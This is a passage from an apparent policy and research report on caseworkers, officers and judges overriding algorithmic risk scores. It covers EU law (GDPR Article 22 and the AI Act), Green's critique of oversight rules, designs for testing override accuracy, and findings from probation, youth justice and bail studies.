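An agency can collect other evidence to tell these explanations apart. If time is the obstacle, overrides should be rarer where caseloads are heavier, and should increase if the agency shortens the justification. To measure disagreement, a supervisor could ask staff to record their own level for a sample of cases before the software displays the score. If staff initially disagree with 8 percent of scores but override only 1 percent, most of their disagreements don't lead to overrides, and interviews could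 help establish why. Logging edited answers would reveal workarounds, such as a counsellor changing an answer after seeing the result.

Training alone may not change much, since a course on automation bias would not lengthen a five-minute interview. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish tool, identifies four kinds of influence on how staff oversee such systems: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

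### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually have to rely on an authorising law. A separate EU directive places similar restrictions on police work.

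The word "solely" gives agencies an incentive to add a person at the end of the process, however little that person does. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The UK regulator has taken the same view of decisions that someone merely "rubber-stamped".

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain how the score was produced, and the agency, which could, would have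 no duty to do so.

A public agency that buys scores from an outside company is in much the same position as the lender. If an agency computes its own scores, the question is whether its own decision was solely automated. In both cases, a written right to override is unlikely to settle the matter, because a court can look at what staff actually do. An agency whose staff left 99.4 percent of results unchanged would need other evidence that they had considered each case. A manager needs to know whether staff are too trusting or too busy, but in either case the score determines the result for the person scored.

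If regulators treat frequent agreement with scores as a warning sign, an agency worried about Article 22 could raise its override rate by encouraging staff to change scores for weak reasons. Its decisions would then look more human but probably be less accurate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets more specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

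A rule that lets workers raise a risk level but not lower it is hard to reconcile with Article 14, because they cannot disregard a score that is too high. The Act requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", which may leave room for limits on frontline staff. An agency would still be legally safer if someone, perhaps a manager, could lower the level.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public services should plan for the earlier date because Annex III lists their uses.

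Annex III includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does. It also includes tools that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, which would probably have covered the Polish profiling. It does not name child protection. A model that determined which families qualified for a support service might count as an eligibility tool. A model that ranks hotline reports for investigation fits that category poorly, because an investigation is not a benefit that families qualify for.

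The tool must also meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A predictive model trained on past records, like the AFST, would meet it. A short form with fixed weights, like the SDM risk assessment, may not. A European child protection agency could therefore use a tool that strongly influences decisions but is not covered by Articles 14 and 26. Article 22 could still apply, because it does not depend on this definition.

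### Green's objection to human oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people are mostly unable to do.

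Studies have found that people often misjudge an algorithm's output. In one, London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In experiments, people have tended to reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice, and explanations of the output often increased their trust even when the output was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies partly on trained overseers, and for the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which recommends adequate training and support for operators.

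Green attributes the difficulty to the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff do, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making their own predictions.

The second part of the argument is that once an agency can point to a person with the power to override, it can adopt a poor tool and blame that person for the results. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. VioGén exposes officers to similar blame. If a man kills a woman whose case was rated low risk, the file will show that an officer could have raised the level and did not, whatever the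 officer's workload that day.

American courts have also relied on human discretion as a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green considers this circular because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the court's worries about its accuracy still apply to those sentences.

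Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify in writing why it suits the decision and to show that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would continue to monitor overrides after adoption. If a tool needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

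Before public bodies use most high-risk systems, the AI Act requires them to assess the effect on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, but not to show that those measures work.

Green also says researchers still need to evaluate safeguards such as written justifications and supervisor approval, both of which are standard in the SDM override rules. Poland's experience suggests that requiring a justification can discourage overrides, but it doesn't show whether the requirement discourages bad overrides more than good ones.

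### Errors in individual cases

If agencies respond to this evidence by removing discretion, nobody will be able to correct a score that is plainly wrong about one person. Green accepts this and rejects letting algorithms operate alone. Green also acknowledges evidence against the article's general finding, from an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the AFST's errors.

The experiments may understate what staff can contribute. If participants see only the facts that the algorithm used, they cannot notice a decisive fact that it lacked. A counsellor who learned that a client was homeless knew something that the score could not have revealed. The Polish form had no place for that fact and the client had no right of appeal, so a ban on changing profiles would have removed the last formal way to take it into account.

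Green recommends leaving decisions that require a lot of individual discretion entirely to people unless research shows that an algorithm helps. Child protection probably belongs in that category. But studies comparing tools with unaided judgment mostly favour the tools, so an agency that waits for proof will meanwhile rely on a method that has usually predicted less well.

An agency can reasonably ask for proof before it relies on workers' impressions, but it should not wait for a trial before it corrects a plain mistake. If a worker finds that the score used another person's criminal record, the agency should correct the record and recompute the score at once. The correction should not count towards an override rate that supervisors are trying to keep low.

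## How to test whether overrides improve accuracy

An agency can test its overrides by comparing how well the scored levels and the final levels predicted what later happened to families. The calculation is simple, but the results are harder to interpret because the agency's own decisions affect how often outcomes occur and which ones appear in its records.

### Before anyone looks at outcomes

The agency has to store the scored level and the final level in separate fields so that an override never erases the score. For each override, it should also record the type, direction, date, written reason, default recommendation, action staff took and any services the family received. Requests that a supervisor refused are also worth keeping, because those families make a useful comparison group. The comparison is imperfect, since a good supervisor will have refused the weakest requests.

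The analyst should then fix the outcome and the follow-up period in writing before seeing any results. With three outcomes (a new report, a substantiated report or a removal) and three periods (6, 12 or 24 months), there are nine ways to run the test, and one of them may well favour the conclusion the agency prefers. The obvious choice is the outcome and period the developers built the tool to predict.

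The analyst needs records covering the full follow-up period for every family, so has to leave out recent assessments and families who have moved away. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied overrides of parole supervision levels in Georgia and counted any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanor within three years of the start of supervision. They excluded about 8 percent of parolees, including people who had transferred to another state, whose later arrests might not appear in Georgia's records.

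### The before-and-after comparison

The analyst calculates AUC, sensitivity and precision twice, first with the scored levels and then with the final levels. For example, the hypothetical agency from the discussion of one-way rules assessed 1,000 families. Under its two-way rule, workers raised 50 families to high risk, 15 of which had a recurrence, and lowered 50 from high risk, 10 of which had a recurrence. With only two levels, many pairs of families tie, and each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair in the AUC.

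| Families | Measure | Scored level | Final level |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 | AUC | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| | Sensitivity | 53% | 56% |
| | Precision | 40% | 42% |
| The 100 overridden | AUC | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| | Sensitivity | 40% | 60% |
| | Precision | 20% | 30% |

These workers made good choices, but the AUC for all 1,000 families barely changes. Overrides can change the order of a pair only if at least one of its two families was overridden. If an agency overrides 5 percent of the families that recur and 5 percent of those that don't, about 90 percent of pairs (0.95 × 0.95) contain no overridden family, so their order can't change. Suppose poor overrides reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs among the other 10 percent from 68 to 58 percent. The AUC for the whole sample falls by only 0.01, from 0.68 to 0.67, and a manager could easily conclude that the overrides did no harm.

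The analyst therefore needs to repeat the comparison on overridden families alone. The important result is the difference between the two columns. The tool's AUC of 0.43 among these families does not mean that it predicts worse than chance in general, because workers overrode it where they thought it was wrong.

The analyst should also separate upward from downward overrides, and policy from discretionary ones. Within some of these groups, AUC cannot show whether overrides improved accuracy. California's discretionary overrides all raise the level by one step, so the families stay in the same order and the AUC among them stays the same, whether or not the workers judged well. Policy overrides put every family at very high, so the final level cannot rank them and the AUC is always 0.5.

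Recurrence rates are more informative for these groups. In the example, 30 percent of the raised families had a recurrence, compared with 14 percent of the families that workers left at the lower level, so the workers had noticed something relevant. The comparison with the next families by score, described earlier, shows whether it was enough to justify the higher level. For downward overrides, the analyst compares the lowered families (20 percent) with those left at high risk (44 percent). Comparing families with the same number of points is better still, since workers may mostly override scores near a boundary.

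Agencies often have too few overrides for a reliable test. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 20 percent, an agency needs roughly 140 families whose risk level workers raised, even if it has thousands of other families to compare them with. If workers raise the level for 5 percent of families, reaching that number takes about 2,800 assessments.

### What California's validation study tested

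Johnson (2004), in *Effectiveness of California's Child Welfare Structured Decision-Making (SDM) Model*, followed 7,685 families for two years after workers completed the SDM risk assessment. The main result was that, among families that had not received effective services, those with higher scores before any override had higher rates of later maltreatment, regardless of race, ethnicity or county size. The study is therefore direct evidence for the form's scores, but only indirect evidence for the final risk levels, after any overrides, that California agencies act on.

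The two hardly differed, because workers overrode the score for only 114 families, or 1.5 percent. Among those families, the scored levels predicted later maltreatment better than chance, but the workers' levels did not.

That result looks bad for the workers, but 114 families are too few to be sure. If a fifth of them had a recurrence, the AUC would have a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The type of override also matters. If California's present rule already applied, discretionary overrides alone could not have made the workers' levels rank families worse than the form's, because they leave the order unchanged. Policy overrides could have, and workers do not make those as forecasts.

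### Outcomes that nobody sees

An agency may learn the relevant outcome only for the cases on which it acted, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose a hotline receives 100 reports that score high enough to be screened in by default. Screeners override the default and screen out 40 of them, and investigators substantiate 30 of the other 60. Nobody knows how many of the 40 investigators would have substantiated. Dropping those 40 reports from the analysis leaves no overrides to test, while counting them as free of maltreatment makes every override look correct.

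The records alone give only a range for the overrides' accuracy, from all wrong if all of the 40 reports involved maltreatment to all right if none did. An analyst could narrow the range by assuming that reports with the same recorded facts have the same outcomes, whether or not the agency investigated them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why that assumption is risky when the person deciding saw information that the algorithm lacked. The best overrides depend on such information. For example, a screener might close a report because the violent father has just gone to prison. That family then differs from others with the same records in a way that the assumption rules out.

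An agency can reduce the problem by collecting some of the missing outcomes. It could, for example, have someone who does not know why the screener closed the reports review a random sample of them more fully. The problem is milder for the SDM risk assessment, because any family may come back to the agency's attention after the investigation, whether or not the agency opened a case.

### Outcomes that services change

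Even when the agency sees every outcome, its services may have changed some of them, which can hide the accuracy of overrides. Suppose workers raise 100 families to high risk, and maltreatment would recur in 30 of them without help. The higher level brings services that prevent 10 recurrences, so the observed rate is 20 percent. The rate is also 20 percent among families with the same scores whom workers left at the original level. An evaluator who compares the two groups will find no difference and conclude that the workers chose no better than chance, even though the families they raised would have had one and a half times the recurrence rate of the others without the added services.

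The same distortion affects downward overrides. Families whose risk level was lowered don't get the extra services that reduce recurrence among families left at high risk. Effective services therefore make overrides in both directions look less accurate than they were.

Overrides can change the outcomes used to test them, as may have happened with parole in Georgia. Assamidanov and Powell examined 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a threshold between supervision levels. Police rearrested 55 percent of those whom officers had moved to a higher level, 62 percent of those whose scores officers had followed, and 63 percent of those whom officers had moved down. Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to parolees to estimate the overrides' effect. They concluded that closer supervision had reduced rearrests and that less supervision had no significant effect. The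 lower rearrest rate among people moved up may therefore not mean that officers chose the wrong people. If the assignment was not really random, some of the estimated reduction could reflect which people officers moved up.

One way to avoid the distortion is to study overrides that change the risk level but little else, such as California's move from low to moderate. Most of these families should get no more services than they would have otherwise, so their recurrence rates are a cleaner test of the worker's judgment. A move from moderate to high is harder to test because it affects the family more.

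### Outcomes the agency produces

Closer contact can also increase the number of recorded recurrences. Suppose 20 percent of families in each of two groups maltreat a child again. Caseworkers visit the first group every month and learn about 80 percent of those families. The second group has no caseworker, and the agency learns about only half of those families. The recorded recurrence rates will be 16 and 10 percent. Even if workers had raised the first group's risk level at random, their overrides would appear accurate.

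An override can also make removal more likely, since a caseworker who has read "very high" in the file may be quicker to recommend it. These effects make overrides look more accurate than they are, while effective services make them look less accurate. An analyst cannot assume that the two biases cancel out.

Records from outside the agency can help test whether overrides improve accuracy. Hospital staff, for example, record an injury whether or not the agency has an open case. In their randomised trial of a child protection score, Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) linked child welfare records to hospital admissions across the state and measured injuries and other conditions commonly associated with maltreatment. Admissions are not wholly independent of the agency, since a caseworker may take the child to hospital. They also exclude neglect that doesn't lead to one, and they are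 rare enough that an agency needs many families to detect a difference.

### Likelihood, severity and benefit

Recurrence is not a valid test of policy overrides, because agencies require them for the most serious harm even if the family is unlikely to return. A better test is to audit a sample of files to see whether the listed condition was present and whether staff missed it in other families.

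Discretionary overrides may also reflect how serious the possible harm is, whatever the manual requires. In Georgia, parolees whom officers moved up had more past arrests for violence than those whose scores officers followed (an average of 1.32 against 0.92), but fewer for drugs (1.26 against 1.89). Officers may have been trying to prevent serious offences by people who were less likely to reoffend at all. The officers' written reasons would help to show whether this was so, which is another argument for storing them.

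An analyst can allow for severity by giving worse outcomes more weight. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The researchers got results similar to their main analysis when they counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Child protection agencies would find it harder to agree on weights, but even counting serious injuries separately is more useful than relying on a single recurrence rate.

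Workers may also consider how much an intervention would help. One family might have a 40 percent chance of recurrence that services would reduce to 38 percent, and another a 25 percent chance that services would reduce to 10 percent. Ranking the first family higher would score better on an accuracy test, although services would help the second far more. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers in their trial allocated investigations partly by their likely benefit, whereas the algorithm predicted only risk. An override may therefore be a good decision even if it does not improve predictive accuracy.

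### Choosing a study design

Better study designs deal with some of these problems, but each answers a different question.

| Design | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Show the score in randomly chosen cases | Value of the tool to staff | Does not identify which overrides were right |
| Compare workers who receive similar cases | Value of discretion | Needs near-random assignment and an agreed outcome |
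| Study past errors in the score | Value of discretion when the score is faulty | Tells little about correctly computed scores |
| Record a judgment before the score appears | Value of the tool and of discretion, case by case | May change how workers decide |
| Apply a rule in some cases or offices only | Value of that rule | May not carry over to other rules |

#### Showing the score at random

An agency can compute a score for every case but show it in only a randomly chosen half. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how this deals with selective labels. Suppose one group of screeners handles 1,000 reports with the score hidden, another group handles 1,000 with the score shown, and each group closes 600.

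With the score hidden, 60 of the closed reports involve a child who later comes to harm, and 540 do not. With the score shown, the figures are 45 and 555, so screeners who see the score miss 15 fewer children. Nobody can count the unneeded investigations directly, because that would require knowing what would have happened without them. But random allocation means that the same number of families in each group, X, would have been fine if left alone. There are therefore X − 540 unneeded investigations with the score hidden and X − 555 with it shown, which is 15 fewer whatever X is. In total, showing the score prevents 30 errors per 1,000 reports.

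The method assumes that the score affects a family only through the decision. This assumption would fail if workers told parents their risk level and the parents changed their behaviour, as might happen in Arkansas.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that covered nearly 1,900 bail decisions. The tool recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30 percent of cases. Seeing it increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not change the judge's error rate. The method also gives upper and lower limits for how the tool would have done alone. It would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Both results come from one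 county's court, and neither shows which of the judge's departures from the recommendations were mistakes.

An agency that cannot randomise may still find a similar comparison that arose by chance. In a county in the western United States, the case management system could display a new risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared how decisions changed in the morning and afternoon sessions after the score was introduced. This comparison is valid only if decisions in both would otherwise have followed the same trend. The effects faded over time, so an agency that ran such a study for only a few months could overstate the tool's long-term effects.

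#### Comparing workers

Angelova and colleagues measured the value of judges' discretion to override an algorithm. A judge who overrides the algorithm may be stricter or more lenient than it is without being any better at predicting misconduct, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

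Part of that benchmark can't be observed, because judges detained some of the low-scoring defendants. However, the court assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so their records supply most of the missing information. For each judge, Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of released low-scoring defendants against the release rate, then extended the line to a hypothetical judge who would release them all.

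On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate, but 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm. A before-and-after test on pooled data would not have shown this difference between judges, which is a reason to break down results by worker or team when there are enough cases.

A child protection agency could use this design if each hotline call goes to the next available screener, but not if supervisors give difficult families to experienced staff. The design also requires agreement on what workers are trying to achieve. Bail judges in the study had a narrow legal task, to release as many people as possible while limiting missed court dates and new crimes. Screeners also have to consider severity and whether an investigation would help, so a screener who seems unskilled when judged on one outcome may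 have been pursuing another.

#### Using mistakes in the score

A technical fault in Allegheny County caused the AFST to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether screeners departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. The paper points out that deliberately showing wrong scores in a trial would be unethical. An agency can prepare to study accidental errors by storing each displayed score and the data behind it, then recalculating the score later. The weakness of this test is that screeners can spot a faulty input more easily than they can spot a family whose correctly computed score is misleading.

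Researchers can ethically vary the score reviewers see by choosing at random between two defensible models. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports such an experiment in selective college admissions. Which model's score reviewers saw did not systematically affect their decisions. That is reassuring if the choice of model is arbitrary, but it does not show that reviewers were catching errors, since they might have paid little attention to either score.

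#### Recording a judgment first

An agency can test accuracy as well as measure disagreement by asking workers to record their own risk level before they see the score. It then has the worker's first judgment, the score and the final level for each family. The most informative cases are those where the first judgment and the score differ. In these cases, the tool helped if workers who changed their minds were usually right to do so, and discretion helped if workers who kept to their first judgment were usually right.

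An agency may need many such cases, because people seldom change their minds. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Writing down a judgment may make people more reluctant to abandon it. An agency could check this by asking for a first judgment in a random half of cases and comparing override rates in the two halves. Selective labels and the effects of services remain a problem in both halves.

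#### Testing a rule

None of these designs directly tests a rule such as "workers may raise but not lower". To test one, the agency has to keep the score the same and vary the rule. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even though the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person making it, perhaps because a judge who follows it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A default in child protection could have the same effect, so evidence about a score shown without a default may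 not apply to the same score with one.

Grimon and Mills used their trial data to estimate what would have happened if investigation had been mandatory above a certain risk score. This is cheaper than running a second trial but relies on more assumptions.

An agency that wants to let workers lower risk levels as well as raise them could introduce the change in half its offices, chosen at random, and keep the one-way rule in the rest. Randomizing whole offices is better than randomizing individual workers because colleagues discuss cases and share supervisors. The agency would then compare outcomes for all families in the two groups, including those whose risk level nobody changed, because the new rule may also free staff time for them.

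## What overrides did to accuracy in probation and youth justice

Many studies in probation and youth justice have compared the risk level computed from a score with the final level after any override. Agencies there often record both levels, and researchers can use police and court records to see who later reoffended. Child protection has few such studies, and Johnson's in California included only 114 overridden families. The criminal justice studies are therefore the best available evidence on what happens when staff change a computed level, although child protection workers predict different events from different information.

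*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC was 0.674 for the scored levels (95 percent confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 for the final levels after override (0.540 to 0.646). The final levels were still better than chance, but staff would have been more accurate if they had kept the scored levels.

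That average can combine overrides based on an officer's view of one person with overrides that follow from a policy of raising the risk level of everyone with a certain type of conviction. A very large study of US federal probation shows how much this difference matters.

### Federal probation

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people whom federal probation officers assessed between 2012 and 2017. The officers used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which adds up 15 items on matters such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total places each person in one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high.

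Federal policy allowed policy overrides for people with sex offence convictions, persistent violence or severe mental illness, and for young people with long criminal records. Officers had to write a full justification for a discretionary override. Both kinds needed a supervisor's approval. Officers changed 10.6 percent of risk levels, and about 99 percent of those changes were upward. The outcome measured was a new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour within 24 months.

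| Type of override | People | AUC, scored level | AUC, final level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex offence policy explains much of the overall fall in accuracy. Officers using it put 93 percent of people at the high level. Within this group, 6.5 percent of those the tool had scored as low risk were arrested again, compared with 25 percent of those it had scored as moderate. The override put nearly all of them at the same level, which hid this difference.

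Cohen and colleagues also describe a Canadian study by Schmidt and others in which staff had raised the risk level of 74 percent of the young people with sexual offences. The overrides made the levels less accurate for sexual, violent and non-violent reoffending. The separate result for sexual reoffending matters because a defender of the policy could say that it aims to prevent sexual offences, which are much rarer and more serious than arrests in general.

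The discretionary overrides are a better test of officers' judgment, and they reduced accuracy much less. Comparing arrest rates helps show what the officers got wrong. Cohen and colleagues matched people who had a discretionary override with people who had similar scores and backgrounds but no override. The matched group's arrest rates below are calculated from their regression results.

| Level | No override (matched group) | Overridden, by scored level | Overridden, by final level |
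|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Low/moderate | 17% | 21% | 8% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29% | 18% |
| High | 37% | too few people | 22% |

The officers seem to have recognized people whose risk was higher than their scores indicated. Among people the tool scored as low/moderate, 21 percent of those with an override had a new arrest, compared with 17 percent of those without one. The difference at the moderate level was smaller but in the same direction. But the officers raised these people too far, by a full level or more, when their actual risk was only slightly above average for their original level. Among people whose final level was "high", 37 percent had a new arrest if the tool had set that level, but only 22 percent if an officer had.

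### Could closer supervision explain the result?

People whose level an officer raises usually get closer supervision, which may prevent some of the arrests the officer expected. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate among overridden people was 15 percent under both the scored and the final levels. That argument is wrong because both figures describe the same people and the same arrests, so they would be identical however effective supervision was.

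The matched comparison is a better answer. People at the same final level should get roughly the same supervision, whether the tool or an officer put them there. Yet the arrest rate was 37 percent for those placed by the tool and 22 percent for those officers had moved up. Supervision alone can't easily explain that gap, because it would have to work far better for the second group.

Supervision could still hide some of the officers' skill in choosing whom to raise, as it may have in the Georgia parole study by Assamidanov and Powell. So the federal officers may have been better at spotting people of above-average risk than the table suggests, but they still raised them too far.

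Conversely, a mistaken upward override could help cause the offence that seems to justify it, especially with young people. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, cites research suggesting that handling a young person at too high a risk level can increase offending.

### Reasons that the score already included

The federal officers' written reasons help explain why they raised people's risk levels too far. The most common reason was a drug or alcohol problem, which officers gave for 25 percent of the discretionary overrides that the researchers coded. Others included failure to comply with supervision (12 percent) and criminal history (10 percent). The tool already counts all three. Cohen and colleagues report that more than half of the reasons repeated something in the score, and they think officers believed the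 tool gave these facts too little weight.

This is the "doubling down" that Evident Change warns Arkansas child protection workers against. It happened even though supervisors had to approve every federal override. Federal policy also required a comprehensive justification, but even a comprehensive one can count the same drug problem twice.

Some reasons for overrides had little to do with risk. Officers cited electronic location monitoring for 9 percent of the coded overrides, probably because it made the case more work. They may have been right that these people needed more of an officer's time, but they recorded this as a higher risk of reoffending, which will mislead anyone who later uses the final levels to judge risk.

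Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise against banning overrides. They think officers who could not override might supervise low-risk people more closely than their risk level called for, or adjust the assessment answers to get the level they wanted. They recommend overriding sparingly. The tool developers they cite suggest limits of 2 to 10 percent of assessments, but nobody has established the best rate.

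### Young people in Quebec and Ohio

Staff in youth justice have often overridden scores more freely. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied 597 young people in a metropolitan region of Quebec. The YLS/CMI (Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory) adds up 42 items to give one of four risk levels, and its guidance reserves overrides for exceptional cases. Youth workers overrode 32.5 percent of the levels, raising 30.3 percent and lowering about 2 percent.

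The final levels did not predict new convictions any better than the scored levels, even though there were enough overrides that any real skill should have been easy to see. Workers were more likely to raise the level of young people who had high scores for criminal history, friends, personality or attitudes. All four are already part of the total score, so these workers may also have been counting them twice.

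Workers in Quebec usually complete the first assessment between the finding of guilt and sentencing, to help the judge choose a sentence. An override that mistakenly raises the risk level could therefore affect supervision and also contribute to a harsher sentence, which might itself change the likelihood of a new conviction.

McCafferty studied a statewide sample of about 11,000 young people in Ohio who were assessed with the Ohio Youth Assessment System. Staff overrode 7 percent of the scored risk levels. The scored levels predicted reoffending better than the final levels after overrides, though both were predictive. The difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because overrides this rare barely affect accuracy across a whole sample.

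Papp, Campbell and Miller (2020) found a stronger effect when they studied the same tool in one large Midwestern county. *Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System* focused on young people who had committed sex offences, in a sample of 3,235. After overrides, the risk levels no longer significantly predicted new court petitions or findings of guilt. Staff had often justified the overrides by the seriousness of the offence or the young person's need for treatment, neither of which necessarily means that someone is likely to reoffend.

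*Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (2023) reports that, in a sample of 1,259 young people, accuracy similarly fell to chance among those whose risk levels were overridden. Only about 136 had an override, so the final risk levels may have kept some accuracy that the study was too small to detect.

Scored levels were also more accurate in larger samples of adults. In Ontario, staff overrode 15.4 percent of levels in a database of 40,539 people, and 94 percent of the changes were upward. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found that the final levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the scored levels.

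Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools. Wormith received royalties from a related tool, and Cohen and Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers federal probation. But the same pattern appears across several agencies and different tools, so one team's interests are unlikely to explain it.

Few studies have found that overrides improved prediction. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, mention an early one, but it included only 19 people whose scores were overridden.

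### Whose level staff raise

Frechette and Lussier examined who gets an override, using the records of 15,744 adults serving sentences in Quebec. Practitioners changed 4.1 percent of risk levels, about an eighth of the rate that Parent and colleagues found among the province's youth workers. The adult tool belongs to the same family as the YLS/CMI, so the difference probably comes more from local practice than from the form's design.

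The strongest predictor of an override was a low score. Practitioners overrode the scores of 12.6 percent of people with 10 points or fewer out of 43, and 2.3 percent of those with higher scores. Among low scorers with a current conviction for a violent or sexual offence, the rate was 29.8 percent. When the practitioner also saw signs of an intimidating or controlling personality, the rate was 54.1 percent, and all of these overrides were upward.

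Frechette and Lussier suggest that overrides arise when the predicted risk doesn't match how the practitioner thinks the case should be managed. For example, a man with a steady job, no earlier convictions and no drug problem has seriously injured someone. The tool gives him a low score because people like him seldom reoffend, but a practitioner who has just read about the injury may find that score hard to accept.

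When practitioners raise people with low scores to the high level because their offences are serious, this groups them with people who have many more of the characteristics that predict reoffending. A smaller share of the high level then goes on to reoffend, and the lower levels lose some of the people least likely to reoffend. The final levels therefore separate people less clearly by their likelihood of reoffending, even if a practitioner was right that a particular person needed close attention.

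This account applies mainly to upward overrides, which make up most of the evidence. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, which Cohen and colleagues describe, 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy among the overridden people also fell. This is a reason not to assume that letting staff both raise and lower levels would solve the problem, but 144 people are too few to settle whether staff can lower levels accurately.

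### The judges who did better than the algorithm

Some people may override well even when overrides reduce accuracy on average. Few of these studies had enough cases to assess officers individually, but the study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues had enough to compare judges. It covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

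Only 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. Luck alone did not explain these differences. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point higher than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later half was 0.69 points higher on average.

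The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they overrode at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. An agency could not have found its best decision-makers by looking for low override rates or years of experience. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this may be a coincidence, because none of the other background characteristics showed a clear relationship.

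The better judges differed from the weaker ones in using facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

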